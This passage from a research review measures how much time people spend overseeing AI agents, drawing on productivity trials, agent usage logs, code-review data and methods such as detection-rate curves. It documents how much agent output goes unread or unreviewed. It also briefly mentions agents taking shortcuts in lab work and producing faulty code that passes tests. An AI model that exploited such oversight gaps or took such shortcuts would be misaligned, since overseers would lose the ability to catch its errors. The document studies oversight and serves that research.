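The total rises to 34% without a correction for task length, because the coin flip happened to assign somewhat longer tasks to AI. The study had only 16 developers, and a statistical method better suited to small groups gives an interval of −0.2% to 42% for the 19% estimate, which just includes no effect.

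Lijo also tried to estimate the share of tasks on which AI had helped. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are compatible with any share from 3% to 82%. A trial like METR's can therefore estimate AI's average effect, but developers can't use it to decide which jobs to hand to an agent.

The closest thing to a count of escaped errors is the time developers spent on fixes after another person reviewed their work. Where METR recorded this time, it averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 minutes without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the work done with AI, which took longer, had fewer errors.

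### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero. METR believes the real gain was probably larger, but considers its data only weak evidence of the size.

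The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. That fits METR's suspicion, since most of the missing tasks would have been of that kind.

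Agents have also made tasks harder to time. In early 2025, developers mostly stayed with the tool while it worked. By the end of the year, some started an agent and turned to an unrelated task, or ran several agents at once. They told METR they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and its overseer attends to it for 15 minutes, a trial could record either number, or something in between.

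Other estimates avoid the recruitment problem but don't measure time. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported a 3-times change in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier perception gap. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

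### Reviewing a day's work in under two hours

Outside software, the most detailed timings come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks based on real work by accountants, engineers, nurses and people in 41 other occupations. Experts compared AI-made documents, spreadsheets and other deliverables with ones made by a human professional, without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

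Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much a professional would save by trying the model first. Let *H* be the time to do the task by hand, *R* the time to review the model's attempt, *M* the time the model takes and *w* the chance that its attempt is good enough. If the professional redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

The calculation is the same as for checking a route through a maze, with the model's running time added. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the human's 39% of the time. Review takes 109 minutes, and in the other 61% of cases the professional spends 404 minutes doing the task. The average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the professional is 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

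The professional could also reject the first attempt and ask for another, reviewing each one until the model succeeds. At GPT-5's success rate, this takes between two and three attempts and about 291 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeds much less often, retrying increases the time needed.

| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
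|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

A professional who reviews every output saves time only if the model succeeds more than about 28% of the time, because running the model and reviewing its output takes 28% as long as doing the task by hand.

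All four models are from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would give a gain of about 2.1 times with one try. If a model never failed but someone still reviewed everything, the professional would spend 109 minutes on the review and 4.5 waiting, which would limit the gain to about 3.6 times (404 divided by 113.5). If the model answered instantly, the limit would be 3.7 times. To reach ten times, the review would have to take less than 36 minutes.

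Lijo uses this ceiling as the upper end of a range. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a failed attempt is worthless, but a professional can often repair a draft faster than they can start again. When graders reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts again, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". If repairs take anywhere from no time to as long as a complete redo, the gain with one try is between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Lijo points out that OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that includes only the time the model takes.

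The 109-minute figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it measures grading, not review. The graders were new to each task, so they had to read the request and any source files. They also had to compare the model's work with someone else's and write a detailed justification. A manager who had set the task would already know most of the background and might need half the time, in which case the ceiling would be almost 7. But review could also take longer than grading, because a grader can prefer one spreadsheet to another without tracing every figure in it, while someone who has to sign the spreadsheet may want to trace them all. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bad attempt.

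The 404 minutes are also uncertain. They come from professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same tasks, which would put the ceiling at about 5.

A later study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), reports how long each GDPval task took an expert working alone and an expert using AI. The time with AI includes setting up, prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting. Experts using AI spent about 23% less time on average, weighted by each occupation's share of the economy. That is a speedup of 1.3 times, near the bottom of Lijo's range.

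The experts don't seem to have saved this time by lowering their standards. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work. However, another AI model judged the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

### Reviewing only some of the cases

The ceiling applies when someone reviews every output. An organisation can get past it by sending people only the outputs the AI is least sure of, as Jain and colleagues did with fact-checking. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Scale AI tested how well this works with different agents. Sixteen agent systems audited patients' records, answering questions such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer that question, an agent had to find the time of the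 scan, establish the patient's earlier blood values and apply a clinical standard to the later ones. Each answer came with a stated confidence, and a clinician would take over the cases where it was too low.

Chatrath and colleagues used part of the 750 cases to find the rule that reached a target accuracy with the least human review, then tested it on the cases they had held back. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% accuracy required a person to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At those rates, clinicians at a hospital with 1,000 audits would review 96 fewer with Sonnet 5, even though it was slightly less accurate on its own.

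Two equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review, because the amount depends on both how many errors an agent makes and how well its confidence separates those errors from its correct answers. If its confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, a reviewer has to check many correct answers to find each error.

The percentages are shares of cases, and nobody timed the clinicians. The cases an agent is unsure about may well be the ones that take a person longest. The result also depends on an assumed accuracy for the reviewer. The 76% target is low, since it would still leave up to 240 of the 1,000 audits wrong.

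### Code review for agent-written changes

Software developers often submit a change as a pull request, which a second person reviews before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer comments on the change, asks for corrections or approves it. Agents now write many of these changes, so the time spent reviewing them is an important part of oversight time. No study from 2026 appears to have measured it.

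Researchers have timestamps, which measure elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing. If a developer submits a change at five in the afternoon and a colleague approves it at nine the next morning, the record shows 16 hours, whether the colleague read it for three minutes or fifty. The record may also start too early. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, reports that developers there opened pull requests before the work was ready for review, so the time until the first approval includes some of the programming.

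*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports an older figure from Google that gives a rough sense of scale. Developers there spent about 60 minutes actively shepherding each change from submission to integration. That time covers getting a change through review, such as answering comments, and is little guide to how long a reviewer spends reading.

Review counts give indirect evidence of the time people spend on review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 output had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated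 reviewers covered more changes than people did.

If the reviewers had no more hours than before, they were spending half as long on each change. The data from He and colleagues can't confirm this, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. Developers reversed changes or fixed them later at about the same rates as before, which is mildly reassuring, but those rates only include faults that somebody noticed.

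Studies of open-source projects seem to conflict on whether agents' changes get more or less attention. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of those by people, and the agents' pull requests spent less time in review. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), based on 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code. Both findings could be true if reviewers let many of the agents' changes through quickly and spend longer on the rest.

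Some of the extra discussion is also not review in the usual sense. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on changes written by people. Of the agents' pull requests with any recorded review, 58% were reviewed only by other agents.

Review seems to decline most where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Their contributors' typical code output nearly tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. Throughout that period, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a review. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the share reviewed fell below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only projects that were active the whole time.

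Reviewers report the opposite trend. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. If they still had doubts at the end, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a colleague's. Reviewers may sincerely hold these standards but lack the time to apply them to twice as many changes. METR's trial also gives reason to doubt people's accounts of how AI has changed their own work.

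## Usage records and interviews from people who run agents

The developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so records of what people do with agents are a useful addition to their own accounts. Companies that make agents have these records for millions of sessions, but the records cover the agent's time well and the overseer's time poorly. Interviews and fieldwork provide more detail on how people check the work, but they cover few people and include almost no timings.

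### What a log records

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code at 10:00 to fix a bug. The agent works for 45 seconds and stops, and the developer sends the next request at 10:06. The log records the agent's 45 seconds of work as a turn, followed by a gap of five and a quarter minutes. It also records any approvals, refusals and interruptions, but not whether the developer spent the gap checking the code or taking a break.

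When a log records a human decision, the judgment behind it may still be mostly the agent's. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which favoured options that the researchers had assigned to it at random. The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, though a log would record the choices as their own. If they had ignored its preference, a choice between two equally popular options would have matched it only half the time. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake.

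An older method fills some of these gaps by asking people what they were doing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code. The programmers then watched their own recordings and labelled each stretch with one of twelve activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or thinking about whether a suggestion was right. They spent roughly half their time on activities involving Copilot, including more than a fifth of their total time checking suggestions.

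Some programmers accepted a suggestion first and checked it later. A log that timed checking only from when a suggestion appeared to when the programmer accepted it would miss that later work. Self-labelling captures it if people correctly remember what they were thinking, but labelling takes a lot of effort. Copilot's suggestions were also far shorter than the changes agents now make, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

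### How long agents run between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used logs to measure how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The median for the open-source developers in SWE-chat was about 20 seconds. The longest turns changed much more, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

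It then fell a little. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holidays to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise stayed smooth when new models came out, which suggests better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious jobs.

Turn length is a poor measure of how much an overseer has to check, because a faster model does the same work in less time. One of Anthropic's models has a fast mode that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on producing text, the fast mode would shorten it to 18 minutes, but the overseer would have just as much to read.

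Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured the amount of work directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four user prompts, and each prompt led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 250 words a minute, that output would take almost ten minutes to read, while a person could read fewer than 200 words during the median turn of 45 seconds. The average output and the median turn come from different samples, but the gap is so large that most users can't be reading everything as it appears.

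### Whether experienced users oversee less

The February study also compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

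Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users oversee the agent differently but not necessarily less.

The counts support "differently" well, since approvals fell as interruptions rose, but "not less" is much harder to establish from them. Refusing an action at a permission prompt stops the agent just as interrupting it does, so a fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions. Suppose a new user gets three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, in line with the 97% approval rate Anthropic later reported. About 9% of turns would then contain a refusal, in addition to the 5% with an interruption. A user on full auto-approval would interrupt 9% of turns and refuse nothing.

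The agent may also do more in each turn for experienced users, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. In the later study, each prompt led to about five actions when a model rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve when it rated the user an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by the same amount, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. These are not real estimates, because skill at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but they show that interruptions could rise per turn while falling per action.

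Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. According to a model's classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

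The comparison is also between different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Auto mode has since become the usual starting mode, so new users today may behave differently.

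Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a model judged whether each task had succeeded, so the figures don't show how many errors both the staff and the model missed.

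Agents also start many of the exchanges. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. A good question can save an overseer from searching the trace for a decision that matters. But the overseer still has to understand the options, and the analysts who followed the agent's random preference show how easily people can accept a suggestion without weighing it.

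### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff use agents so heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents, which staff direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own. The researchers conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents can produce.

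*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. But for most of that time, nobody may have been working on the session.

An agent might work for 10 minutes, after which the developer checks the result for 5 minutes and spends 35 in a meeting before sending the next request. The agent has waited for 40 of the 50 minutes, or 80% of the time, but the oversight took only 5 minutes. If a faster agent did the same work in 5 minutes, the waiting share would rise to 89%, even though the developer did nothing differently.

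Running several agents inflates the figure further. If a developer has five finished sessions and spends one minute on one of them, all five wait during that minute. The developer's attention really is scarce here, but the log records five minutes of waiting for one minute of human work. A session that someone forgot to close may also keep adding waiting time, even though nobody intends to return to it.

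In a blog post about the study, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent uses hardly any computing power, so a company may lose little by letting some wait. The loss depends on which tasks are delayed and how urgent they are.

Agents can also be inactive for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour run in which agents built 11 features for a phone app. Another agent managed them, approving plans and starting each new job. The model was working 26% of the time. The rest included tests, builds, checks in a phone simulator, and waiting for the managing agent's next message.

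Blahunka's rules show how many choices go into such a figure. If two operations overlapped, the more resource-intensive one got the time. Any second after an agent had finished its turn counted as idle. An analysis agent sorted the commands, and about 10% of the time was expected to be misclassified. This is one developer's record of one night, but it shows that an agent's active time can be a small share of the total even when no person is involved. Anthropic's 80% is supposed to count only time spent waiting for people, so it depends on separating that from other waiting.

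### Reading everything the agents write

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token. By this estimate, non-technical employees would need about half the working week. Hochstein lists the estimates for individual departments.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
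|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so nobody in engineering or research could read all of their weekly output. Under the study's assumptions, an engineer's weekly output is about 6.4 million words, which would take 424 hours to read. A typical session in Anthropic's study of Claude Code users has four prompts and would produce about 2,400 words for each, or 9,600 words in total. If the two studies count output in the same way, an engineer's weekly output equals that of more than 600 typical sessions, so engineers at Anthropic are a poor guide to the workload of an ordinary developer.

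The estimate for engineers is so high that the exact reading speed hardly matters. Someone who skimmed at 500 words a minute would still need 212 hours. Someone checking code would probably read more slowly than 250 words a minute and would also have to run tests or consult other documents, which the estimate doesn't include.

Few overseers need to read every word, though. An agent's output can include abandoned drafts, repeated attempts and routine remarks about which file it will open next. An engineer who read for eight hours a week could cover about 2% of the output. That might be enough if the 2% contained every important decision, but the engineer would need a way to find it. The estimate is therefore a good reason to reject complete reading as a form of oversight in engineering, but we can't tell from it how many hours good oversight would take.

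Non-technical staff come closer to being able to read everything. Twelve hours a week is a lot, but a marketing department might accept it for documents it is about to publish. A lawyer with 26 hours of reading would have 14 hours left in a 40-hour week for all other work, including checking whether what they had read was right.

### Work on managing agents

Employees have responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring groups of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. According to Hochstein, the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. Some employees wrote instructions for jobs involving several agents, and others set up one agent to review another's work or to sort the requests that agents send to people.

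Sorting requests from agents can be useful because agents are bad at showing how urgent each request is. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as they would with a bleeding finger. An overseer with many agents has to open each request to find out how urgent it is, which takes time even if the answer is simple.

The 22% is a share of sessions, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, gives it as the share of time that employees spend managing agents. If the meta-work sessions were shorter than average, they would take up less than 22% of session time, and session time is only part of the working day.

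Meta-work also differs from oversight time. It includes building a dashboard for agents, which doesn't involve checking any actions, and it may leave out time spent reviewing an agent's code in an ordinary coding session, which is oversight. The rise from 10% to 22% is good evidence that managing agents has become a larger part of the job at Anthropic, but it can't be converted into minutes of oversight.

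These results may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic sells the agents it is studying, and the Guardian reported when the study was released that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November. Outside researchers the newspaper quoted questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. One employee described constant pressure to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. People at a company with less pressure, or with slower and fewer agents, might leave less unread.

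### Shortcuts that developers describe

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also limited how much they checked. They skimmed agents' work, relied on plans they had agreed on with the agent, and treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight.

All three shortcuts save time but can fail. Skimming works best when a mistake is obvious. An agent can depart from its plan, and faulty code can pass every supplied test, as it did in the Billing task. A developer would have to know what the tests cover before treating a pass as proof that the code works, and finding out takes some of the time the shortcut was supposed to save.

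Thirteen of the 17 developers interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve used agents every day. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users because they expected others to have even more trouble. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part. The interviews show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but not how often they do so, how many minutes the shortcuts save or how many errors the shortcuts let through.

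In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A developer who read only the end of the trace would often miss both the error and the earlier evidence against it. But the study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how much an overseer would gain by reading the middle of every trace, when most runs may be fine.

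### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, where an agent let one fruit fly stand in for a group, researchers were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory work by methods that scientists would accept. This gave them a particular reason to check carefully, but they still did not watch the agents continuously. They wrote tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the outputs, traces and logs afterwards.

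The team reviewed the work closely and found problems that a plausible result could hide, including shortcuts, misaligned data and a flawed reference that the agent's answer was supposed to match. A flawed reference complicates measuring oversight, because a reviewer who trusts it can reject good work or accept bad work while following the procedure perfectly.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires the overseer to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it and intervene in time. An interruption in Claude Code's logs is evidence of control and timely intervention, but it is little evidence that the overseer understood the system or saw enough of its actions. The absence of an interruption is even harder to interpret, because the overseer may have understood everything and found no fault, or may not have known there was anything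 to look for.

Passi and Singh also warn that people can become complacent with a reliable agent. The rise in auto-approval in Anthropic's data is equally consistent with complacency and justified trust. Passi and Singh's fieldwork provides detailed cases but not hours or detection rates, and a team whose job is to test agents presumably checks their work more closely than one that just wants an answer.

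### Limits on agents in use

Some organisations limit how far an agent can go before someone checks it. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 case studies, and found that 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty, which helps to explain why they preferred simple systems they could control.

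Claude Code also took an average of ten actions per prompt, but the similarity may not mean much. Builders reported the ten-step limit, while the Claude Code average comes from logs, and a "step" can be anything from opening a file to sending a payment. An agent may take ten steps in less than a minute, so such a limit can require very frequent attention without ensuring that the person reads anything. The survey also dates from 2025, before agents at Anthropic worked more hours than its employees did.

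Data from other companies' use of Anthropic's models suggest that close supervision becomes less common as tasks get harder. In the February study, Anthropic used Claude to classify whether a person was involved in agents' actions, across a large sample. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. They could also be too low in some cases, since a company may have someone review the finished work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

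## Whether oversight time can be measured reliably

Researchers can time a review to the second, but none of the studies described so far shows that the times would be similar with other reviewers and other faults (reliability), or that people spent the measured time understanding the work (validity). A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it reflects what the researcher wants to know. For example, the time between opening and closing a file is easy to record reliably, but it is a poor measure of oversight if the reader was away from the screen for most of it.

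The most dependable approach is to set the review time in advance and count the faults people catch within it. The average time people choose to spend is much harder to interpret.

### What each kind of study can establish

| Kind of study | Time it records well | Detection rate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of finished work with known faults | From opening the work to a verdict | Yes | Few reviewers, short tasks, many faults |
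| Permission-prompt experiments | Seconds per decision | Yes | Participants have little at stake |
| Timed trials of real work | Total working time | Only with a later audit | Checking is mixed with other work |
| Usage logs | The agent's running time | No | Reading and breaks look alike |
| Interviews | Almost none | No | People misjudge how AI affects their speed |

The study designs that give detection rates are the least like ordinary work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe empirical research on oversight as mostly controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A trial of real work could provide some of the missing evidence by adding the audit that Lijo proposes, in which an auditor looks for errors after the work is finished, without knowing whether the worker had AI.

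Reliability depends heavily on how many different tasks a study uses. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory of educational testing to people working with AI. They point out that a person's score on practical tasks depends greatly on which tasks the person happens to get. If one review has reliability *ρ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then *k* comparable reviews have reliability

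*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.2, each person would need 16 reviews to reach a reliability of 0.8. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each person met only two hidden faults, which is far too few to tell a careful reviewer from a lucky one. The share of people who fixed a fault also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot.

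### What distorts the times

Suppose a reviewer opens an agent's work at 2:00, spends a minute recalling the request, decides at 2:06 that the work is wrong, explains why until 2:08 and finishes repairing it at 2:20. A researcher could truthfully report the oversight time as 5, 6, 8 or 20 minutes, depending on which steps are counted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stopped timing at the verdict, while Dissanayake and colleagues timed whole tasks, including repairs, so their figures aren't comparable.

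Waiting is also hard to classify. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Fernandes, 2026) describes "micro-waits", brief and unpredictable periods when an agent leaves its user idle. Someone who watches the screen for 40 seconds because there is no time to start anything else is occupied but may not be checking anything. As with idle time in logs, researchers should record waiting separately instead of guessing how much of it the user spent paying attention.

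Recorded times can understate how long oversight takes if reviewers have a deadline. In the trace-review study, a timer turned red after five minutes, less than one standard deviation above the average review time of nearly four minutes. The timer probably shortened some of the longest reviews and may have narrowed the measured difference in review time between the two displays.

A deadline can also speed up decisions that would have met it anyway. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Without a deadline, their median time was 1.19 seconds and they were right 86.8% of the time. With a heavy penalty for taking longer than 1.4 seconds, the median fell to 0.70 seconds and accuracy to 77.8%. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response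 deadlines* that this can be sensible because people do best by accepting weaker evidence as a deadline approaches. Reading a trace is a very different task, but an overseer with a fixed review slot has the same incentive.

Practice also changes the results. In the programming study, people fixed far more of the hidden faults in the second round than in the first. If everyone used an old display first and a new one second, this kind of improvement would be mistaken for an effect of the new display. Randomising the order prevents that, and having each person use both displays reduces the effect of large differences in skill.

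A few reviews usually take much longer than the rest, so the choice of average can determine whether AI appears to save time or add it. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The simple average of the two time ratios (1.5 and 0.8) shows a 15% slowdown, and the geometric mean, the kind of average behind METR's 19% figure, shows about 10%, but total time falls by 14%.

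Reviewers may disagree with the answer key. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that their agent consistently priced one museum as if the user were a Washington resident, but did not do so for the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box. Where several answers were reasonable, the answer key used the one that was easiest to reach, so a reviewer who rejected it for a good reason would be marked wrong. Peh and colleagues suggest that when a mark is in doubt, one responsible person should decide and add the ruling to a written set of principles, so that later markers treat similar cases alike.

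### Plotting detection against time

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews more than a century of research on this. In the leading models, a person collects evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides, so a higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate. A short review could therefore mean that the reviewer is skilled, the fault is obvious or the reviewer's threshold is low, and an average time doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

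Adding one accuracy figure to a time measurement often isn't enough. As *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* points out, if people are faster but less accurate in one condition than in another, it is hard to say which condition they performed better in. The two results could come from the same person using different thresholds.

Heitz's solution is to vary the time limit and measure accuracy at each one. In one experiment he describes, people named the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH under limits from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working memory did equally badly when rushed and equally well with enough time, but accuracy rose faster in the group with high working memory. Comparing the groups at a single time limit could therefore have shown a large gap or none, depending on the limit.

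The same method would work for reviews. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives a widely used equation for how performance grows with time, and Lijo uses a simpler version for checking AI drafts. Adapted to the detection rate *D* after *t* minutes, it is

*D*(*t*) = *λ*(1 − e^(−(*t* − *δ*)/*κ*)), for *t* greater than *δ*.

Here *δ* is the time a reviewer needs before finding anything, *λ* is the highest detection rate that extra time can achieve, and *κ* sets how slowly the curve approaches it. With invented values of 1 minute for *δ*, 90% for *λ* and 4 minutes for *κ*, the curve gives these rates:

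| Time allowed | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20% |
| 4 minutes | 47% |
| 8 minutes | 74% |
| 16 minutes | 88% |

To find the minutes needed for a chosen rate, draw a horizontal line at that rate and see where it meets the curve, or calculate

*t* = *δ* + *κ* ln(*λ*/(*λ* − *D*)).

Catching half of the faults takes 4.2 minutes, and catching 80% takes 9.8 minutes. No amount of time is enough to catch 95%, because the curve levels off at 90%. Lijo's version assumes that a steady search eventually finds any fault, so it has no ceiling. That seems too optimistic for faults like the one in the class-times task, which almost nobody caught.

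The horizontal axis has to show the time allowed, not the time people chose to take. People often spend longer on hard faults and still miss them, so plotting chosen times could make extra checking look harmful. Heitz says three time limits are enough to describe a curve and that experiments often use five to eight. A pilot study can establish the range of times people take when nobody hurries them, and the limits should span more than that range.

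### Separating sensitivity from readiness to say "wrong"

A reviewer can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more work. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty work from sound work, called sensitivity, from the readiness to call something wrong. It uses the detection rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means that the reviewer is better at telling faulty work from sound work, and a lower *c* means that the reviewer says "wrong" more readily. Someone who catches 80% of faults and rejects 20% of sound work has a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of 0. Someone who catches 95% of faults but rejects 50% of sound work has a *d*′ of 1.64 and a *c* of −0.82. The second reviewer catches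 more faults because they say "wrong" more readily, although they are no better at telling faulty work from sound work.

These measures help interpret the permission-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Volunteers who saw the actions' combined effect refused more unsafe actions than those with the plainest prompt (75.8% versus 45%), but they also refused more harmless ones. If only their readiness to refuse had changed, they would have refused about 57% of unsafe actions. By this estimate, about 12 points of the 31-point gain came from greater readiness to refuse, and the rest came from being better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones.

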